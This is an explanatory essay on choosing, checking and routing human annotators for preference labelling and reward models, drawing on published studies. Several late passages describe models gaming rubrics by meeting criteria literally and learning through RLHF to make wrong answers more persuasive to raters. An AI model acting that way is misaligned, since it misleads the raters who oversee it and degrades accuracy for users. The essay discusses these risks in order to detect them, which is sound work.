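Annotators who pass a test may be tired or careless a couple of months later. The usual safeguard is to have an expert relabel some of each annotator's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many items that takes for preference labels. On three of four public datasets, the expert would have to check between 100 and 500 items per annotator to tell careful from careless work reasonably well, even under ideal conditions. Most pairs in those datasets are hard enough to choose between that two careful people may well disagree. An annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would need several hundred checks every week, and Liu and colleagues point out that the developer might as well have the expert do the labelling at that point.

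They suggest giving annotators some items twice instead. In their model, an annotator labels a share $\eta$ of items carefully and picks at random on the rest. Even when careful, she sometimes changes her mind, with probability $\delta/2$. Her two labels then match with probability

$$\frac{1 + \eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

If annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time when they are careful and pick at random between two responses when they are not, someone who is careful on 95% of items will match herself on about 93% of duplicates, and someone who is careful on 80% will match on 86%. Telling them apart at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 140 duplicates. If an expert checks the work instead, and would agree with a careful annotator 75% of the time, roughly as at OpenAI, the two annotators' agreement rates with the expert will be 74% and 70%. Telling those apart takes about 1,100 checks.

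Duplicates reveal carelessness but not ignorance or bias. A rater who believes that only long-term ibuprofen use harms the kidneys will give the same wrong label both times, as will one who always picks the longer answer to save effort. A rater who always picks the answer on the left will also look consistent unless the developer swaps the answers the second time.

Factual labelling therefore also needs hidden test items, which have reference labels but look like ordinary work. Some should contain false claims in an assertive tone, because crowd workers missed those most often. Others, like Hartmann's Reddit threads, can have an answer that a rater will find only by opening a source, which shows whether she is still looking things up. Fifty hidden items are too few to measure one rater's accuracy precisely, but they are enough to identify a rater who has stopped checking.

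Developers can also tie pay to these results. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. For each, they calculate how much the developer loses by not being able to observe quality directly. Raising the number of checked items from 100 to 400 cuts this loss to about a quarter of its earlier size under steadily rising pay, but only to about 44% under the bonus. A bonus mainly motivates people close to the threshold, because someone well above or below it gains little by taking more care.

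These results come from a mathematical model in which annotators choose their effort to suit the pay. Real annotators may respond less predictably, as the research by Mason and Watts on higher pay suggests. They may also learn what the developer measures. If pay depends only on giving consistent answers to duplicate items, a rater who always chooses the longer answer will earn the maximum. Paying raters for matching each other penalises anyone who is right when the others are wrong. Paying for accuracy on hidden test items avoids both problems, as long as the reference labels are right and the developer replaces the items before raters learn to recognise them.

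## Dividing the work between general raters, specialists and models

Annotators who have passed their tests still need items that match what they know. The simplest way to divide the work is by subject, so that programmers judge answers about code and general raters judge answers to everyday questions. NVIDIA divided the work this way for a public preference dataset, then trained reward models on the labels from each group.

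### Separate pools for separate subjects

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators compared the answers in 40,476 pairs. General annotators, who judged 18,638 of the pairs, had the lowest entry requirements. Science annotators (4,918 pairs) needed a relevant degree, code annotators (8,857) needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators (8,063) needed fluency in the language. Three to five people judged each pair, and they could use a search engine but not a chatbot.

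The annotators also helped to sort the work. Under the guidelines, everyone outside the code pool had to flag and skip tasks that required them to write or understand non-trivial code. There was no such flag for questions that needed a science degree, so general raters would presumably have labelled any they received. Everyone had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the ibuprofen question would have dropped out of the dataset, along with much of the material for which developers most need specialists.

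Wang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each pool's labels, starting from the same language model. They tested the reward models on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, where a reward model has to score a correct answer above an incorrect one.

| Labels used for training | JudgeBench, coding | JudgeBench, knowledge | RM-Bench, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 59.5% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Science | 66.7% | 63.0% | 68.5% |
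| Code | 54.8% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| Multilingual | 59.5% | 66.2% | 66.8% |

On JudgeBench, the model trained only on programmers' labels (code-only) scored lowest on coding and highest on general knowledge, while the model trained only on scientists' labels (science-only) did the reverse. This is weak evidence against hiring specialists, because JudgeBench seems to contain only 42 coding pairs (the coding scores are all multiples of 1/42). The code-only model judged 23 of these correctly, the general-only model 25 and the science-only model 28. Even if the science-only model was right on every pair that the code-only model got right, plus five more, an exact McNemar's test would give p = 0.06. On RM-Bench, the code-only model did better than the general-only one.

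Wang and colleagues had asked programmers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, but the coding problems in both tests reward only correct solutions. They suspect that these guidelines lowered the code-only model's scores. Other results from RM-Bench support this. In RM-Bench, a comparison is easy if the correct answer is also longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and hard if the wrong answer has that advantage. The code-only model was right on 94.0% of easy comparisons, the best result of the four, but on only 52.2% of hard ones, which is close to chance. The multilingual-only model scored 86.5% and 80.0%. The code-only model had evidently learned from the programmers' labels to favour long, well-presented answers.

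This comparison couldn't show whether specialists label better, even with more test items, because no two pools judged the same pairs. The general pool also judged almost four times as many pairs as the science pool. The coding prompts came from conversations users had shared by April 2023, while the general and science prompts came from a collection that ran for another year. A different supplier, Translated, managed the multilingual pool, whose annotators gave milder preferences than Scale AI's. A cleaner test would have general raters and programmers label the same pairs under the same instructions, then train a separate reward model on each set of labels.

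For coding, the starting model mattered more than the annotators. Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. Trained on labels from all four pools, such a model scored 45.2% on JudgeBench coding when it started from an ordinary language model and 76.2% when it started from a model trained to reason. Another, trained only on an older NVIDIA dataset that had excluded coding prompts, scored 81.0%. A model that reasons well may need few labels from programmers to judge whether a short program works.

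Agreement within the pools doesn't settle the question either. Weighted κ was 0.90 for the code pool, 0.89 for the science pool and 0.90 for the general pool. But Wang and colleagues calculated κ after keeping, for each pair, the three labels that agreed best and removing pairs on which even those three differed widely. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always choose the same one, so keeping the three labels that agreed best would give perfect agreement (κ = 1).

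The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's six-point scale, and the filter removed nobody when only three people judged a pair. But it can remove the raters who were right. If two of five raters notice a false claim in answer A and call B much better, while the other three call A slightly better, the filter drops the two and the stored label favours A.

Labels from different pools don't always combine well. The reward model trained on all four pools scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for the multilingual-only model. On JudgeBench it scored 68.9%, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on the three English-language pools. Wang and colleagues link this to length and formatting influencing the labels more in some pools than in others. Mixing the pools caused fewer problems for generative reward models, but they need more than 100 times as much computing power to score an answer. A precaution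 that needs less computing power is to record which pool supplied each label, so that the developer can train on the pools separately and compare the results.

### Sending each item to the right person

Dividing work by subject assumes that the developer knows who is good at what. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested how much that knowledge could be worth. They added a number to the Bradley–Terry formula for how reliable an annotator is on a particular comparison:

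$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_B - r_A)\big)$$

If β is 0, the annotator chooses at random. A β of 1 gives the ordinary formula, in which an annotator has a 73% chance of choosing the better option when the two scores differ by 1. With a β of 3, that chance is 95%.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four annotators, each reliable on a different part of a task, and used their choices to train one program to balance a pole on a cart and another to make a simulated figure walk. In five runs of each experiment, sending each comparison to the most reliable annotator instead of a random one raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 for the pole and from 259 to 890 for walking. The improvement in walking is clear, but the pole results varied so widely that the improvement there could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13, t-test).

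These gains are what a developer could achieve with perfect information, because the program knew each simulated annotator's true β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody has this information about real people. They also found that some comparisons fell outside every annotator's expertise. A chatbot's answer about taking ibuprofen and claiming sick pay would pose the same problem, because neither a pharmacist nor an employment lawyer could judge all of it. The developer can split such an answer and send each specialist the part she knows about.

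A developer who doesn't know which annotators are reliable can still try to find out which items are difficult. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method from Microsoft in which a language model labels everything and people correct the labels most likely to be wrong.

1. A language model chooses the better answer in every pair, following written principles and a few examples.
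2. A reward model learns from those choices. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one and ranks the pairs by this margin.
3. Pairs with a large positive margin keep their labels. Pairs with a large negative margin have their labels reversed automatically, because the reward model strongly disagrees with them. People label pairs in between, starting with the most negative margins.
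4. The reward model trains again on the corrected labels and the ones it was confident about, and the process repeats.

The margin can reveal labeling errors because a reward model mostly learns what the labels have in common. If the language model usually picks the more relevant answer but mislabels one pair, that pair will have a low margin.

Xu and colleagues report that RLTHF matched full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. They used two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, and counted a label as correct if it matched the dataset's human preference. Those preferences came from crowd workers and contractors, not from specialists in the subject of the answers. The result is probably the source of a claim in the marketing of annotation services that experts who label 6–7% of a dataset can match a full crowd campaign,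 but it does not support the part about experts. Xu and colleagues mention subject matter experts mainly because a company's own experts may be the only people allowed to see its private data.

The study shows that a model can do most of the routine labelling needed to reproduce general raters' preferences. A language model labelled the other 93–94% of the pairs, which the marketing claim leaves out. If the same split worked for specialist tasks, a specialist who takes six minutes a pair would spend 65 hours labelling 650 pairs instead of 1,000 hours labelling 10,000.

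The method may not carry over, because it looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern. If the language model consistently makes the same mistake about ibuprofen, the reward model will learn it too, the wrong labels will have large positive margins, and no specialist will see them. If a few labels are right, the method may reverse them. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the confident labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 10 pairs in 10,000. If 5% of the confident labels were wrong, a sample of 10 would include none of the wrong ones about 60% of the time. Missing warnings are another weakness, as DeLucia and colleagues found when their models' scores did not reduce the number of medical answers clinicians had to read.

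For specialist facts, the developer should therefore sort pairs by subject first, and only then by how doubtful the label is. Any pair that contains a claim about medicines goes to a pharmacist, however confident the model is. In less risky subjects, general raters or a model can label the easy pairs and pass on the doubtful ones. A specialist then checks a random sample of the labels that nobody doubted. If she finds no errors in 300 of them, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such labels are wrong. If she finds several, the model's confidence is a poor guide in that subject, and more of the subject's pairs should go to specialists.

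### Learning whom to trust

The labels themselves contain evidence about who is reliable. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability while they train a language model on the labels. They treat a label as a mixture of the model's own answer and a random guess:

$$P(y) = \beta\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

Here $y$ is the annotator's label, $P_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model gives it, $K$ is the number of options and β is the annotator's reliability, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and every β together. An annotator's β rises when her labels agree with the model's predictions and falls when they don't.

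This changes how strongly each label affects the model. Ordinary training pulls the model toward every label regardless of who gave it. Under REALM, the pull is multiplied by

$$\frac{\beta\,P_\theta(y)}{\beta\,P_\theta(y) + (1-\beta)/K}$$

Suppose a question has four options and an annotator picks one to which the model assigns a 10% probability. If her β is 0.9, her label keeps 78% of its usual weight and can still change the model's prediction. If her β is 0.1, the label keeps 4%, because it is more likely to be a random guess.

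Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on labels from real crowd workers, including judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, a model trained with REALM was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training and 96.3% for training on the reference labels. With all the labels for each comment, REALM reached 93.5% and a majority vote 84.9%.

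One test of REALM deliberately combined the workers who agreed most with the reference labels and those who agreed least, so the gain should be smaller for a project that screens its annotators. On emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

A single β for each person doesn't suit specialists, since a pharmacist may be excellent on medicines and ordinary on tax. Another version of REALM learns a separate value for each annotator on each subject. In one simulation, each of three annotators was right 90% of the time on one set of questions and 10% on the other two sets. The largest model reached 61.4% accuracy with REALM, 54.9% with ordinary training and 64.8% with correct labels. In principle, a developer could use such estimates to decide who gets the next item. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's program was given this information and didn't have to estimate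 it.

Nobody in these studies tried that with preference labels, which are a difficult case because they usually record a choice between two answers. A guess between two options is right half the time, so it is hard to distinguish from a considered choice. On a test with two options, REALM ranked the annotators correctly but put its reliable annotators' β between 0.28 and 0.44, although they were right 90% of the time. The models in the study were also small, with at most 780 million parameters.

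The two-option test also suggests that REALM depends on what the model has already learned. In the hardest version, two of the three simulated annotators chose the wrong answer 90% of the time, which is much worse than guessing, although the paper calls them "near-random". Their labels formed a consistent pattern and outnumbered the reliable annotator's. The largest model learned that pattern under ordinary training, and its accuracy fell to 26%, but with REALM it reached 76%. REALM probably succeeded because the questions were about everyday objects, and the model had already learned enough about them to favor the reliable annotator's answers.

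A model may have no such head start on drug combinations, so if most raters share a false belief about ramipril, REALM will learn to ignore the pharmacist's labels. It would also give a low β to a rater with unusual preferences, even though she has made no mistake. It is therefore safer to use learned reliability only for labels with a right answer, and to check the estimates against a few hidden test items before reducing any rater's influence.

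### Criteria written by specialists

Specialists can also write a rubric before labelling starts, for other people or models to apply. In the invented painkiller example, a pharmacist might write the criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen | 5 | No | Yes |
| Warns that the three drugs together can damage the kidneys | 4 | No | Yes |
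| Mentions that age or weak kidneys increase the risk | 3 | No | No |
| Keeps to three sentences | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Claims that only long-term use harms the kidneys | −5 | Yes | No |

Answer B earns 11 of the 14 available points (79%), and answer A scores −3. The third criterion is especially useful because, once the pharmacist has written it, anyone who reads answer B can see what is missing.

The medical benchmark HealthBench divides the work between clinicians and a model this way. Developers also use rubrics in training. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes rubric scoring as a popular alternative to general preferences, citing Gunjal et al. (2025), and notes that Google used rubrics alongside learned reward models to train Gemini 2.5.

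A rubric covers only what its author foresaw. If a chatbot invents a false claim, such as that drinking extra water makes the combination safe, its answer loses no points under the rubric above. A model in training could also learn to meet the criteria literally, for example by adding "ask your pharmacist" to answers about cough sweets. Gehrmann points out that varied reward signals can reduce the problems caused by optimising a single one. The developer could combine the pharmacist's rubric with general raters' judgements of tone and relevance, and have a pharmacist read a sample of high-scoring answers to find errors that need new criteria.

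It is also unclear how closely models follow a rubric. Gehrmann cites two studies in which the amount of detail in a model judge's instructions had little effect on its performance, and takes this to mean that such judges rely too much on their own idea of quality. A developer can test this by changing one criterion, for instance to reward long answers instead of short ones, and checking whether the scores change accordingly. Specialists should also apply the rubric to a couple of hundred answers. Comparing their decisions with the model's on each criterion will show whether an error comes from the rubric or the model.

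### Whether reward models have overtaken general raters

Gehrmann argues that existing reward models and automatic metrics often outperform raters without expertise, and that only the best annotations can still improve them. If so, much of a general rater's work is no longer worth paying for. Gehrmann's position paper relies on other studies for this claim, but the claim is consistent with results at Anthropic, whose reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly better than its crowd workers did.

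Gehrmann's own experiments had more mixed results. In one of them, general-purpose language models judged whether news summaries were faithful to their articles. Their verdicts correlated with human judgements at 0.50 at most, but an older, smaller model trained on human labels for this task reached 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed on only 73%. This could mean that the two models are more consistent than people, or that they share mistakes.

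Another experiment tested how well models could identify which of two similar translations people had rated higher. CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with only 550 million parameters, was right on 86% of difficult English to Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, GPT-4o was right on 77% and CometKiwi on 59%. Models, like raters, can be better at some kinds of judgement than others, so a developer should test several on each kind before replacing people with one of them.

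The claim also makes more sense for facts than for matters of taste, where users set the standard. A reward model may predict the majority's choice better than any one user can, but it learned to do so from people's choices and will need new ones when tastes or products change.

Wang and colleagues think that human specialists remain valuable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep hiring them despite having the strongest models. This is only indirect evidence, since companies may ask for more expertise than the work needs. Wang and colleagues also knew of no evidence on how well a language model told to act as a specialist judges answers compared with a real one. Without such evidence, replacing specialists such as pharmacists with a model would be riskier than replacing general raters.

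### Signs of a wrong match in the trained model

If the wrong people supplied the labels, their blind spots will eventually appear in models trained on those labels. Developers can look for these blind spots before release, starting with the reward model.

One sign is that the reward model gives high scores to confident errors. Gehrmann lists a preference for confident-sounding answers among reward models' known biases, and crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive text. To test this, a specialist can write pairs in which the correct answer is cautious and the wrong one is assertive, then a second set of the same pairs with the tones swapped. If the reward model does much worse on the first set than on the second, it has learned to reward confidence. The developer should then have specialists relabel pairs that contain assertive factual claims.

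A similar test can measure how length affects a reward model's scores. RM-Bench has short and long versions of its correct and incorrect answers, and Wang and colleagues used them to test the reward model trained on their three English-language pools. The model scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time. The rate fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer, and to 54.9% when it also had headings and lists. The multilingual model's rate fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3% and then 76.7%.

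The instructions told annotators that length should usually have no direct effect on their preference and that the shorter answer should win a tie, so they don't straightforwardly explain the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Longer answers may often have been better in the training pairs, so that the model learned to score length as a sign of quality. Two of the three annotator pools had to meet specialist entry requirements, so hiring specialists doesn't prevent this bias. Adding pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better should do more to correct it.

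An average score can hide problems like these. On RM-Bench, the code-only model was right 73.5% of the time overall, but its accuracy was close to chance on the hard comparisons. Gehrmann cites research in which a reward model's weak results predicted the quality of the trained chatbot better than its average score did.

Another sign, which appears only after reinforcement learning, is that raters approve more answers even though the answers are no more accurate. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They then approve 75% of all answers (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 70% of them, overall approval rises to 84% even though the chatbot is still right only 70% of the time.

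This risk has been known since at least 2024, when Wen and colleagues released *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Gehrmann summarises the paper as showing that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. General raters' approval rate alone would then suggest that the model was improving, so a developer also needs to track how many wrong answers those raters approve. This requires specialists to label a sample of answers from each new version of the model.

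Replacing the human raters with a model judge may not reveal the problem. NVIDIA trained a chatbot with each of its two main reward models, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers. The score rose from 8.29 to 9.24 with the English reward model and to 8.81 with the multilingual one. Training with the English reward model may have produced better answers, and that chatbot also trained for longer. But in Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 rated longer answers with factual errors above shorter correct ones, so a model judge could give higher scores to answers with the bias that the developer is trying to detect.

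Some persistent errors have nothing to do with the annotators. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the chatbot sometimes gives. Gehrmann mentions the hypothesis that this stage mainly changes how a model responds and adds no new knowledge. If so, even a perfect reward model couldn't supply facts the model lacks. A developer can ask the chatbot the same question about ibuprofen 50 times and have a pharmacist check the answers. If some are right, better labels can make them more common. If none are, the chatbot needs better training material or access to a reliable source, and paying more pharmacists to compare its wrong answers would waste money.
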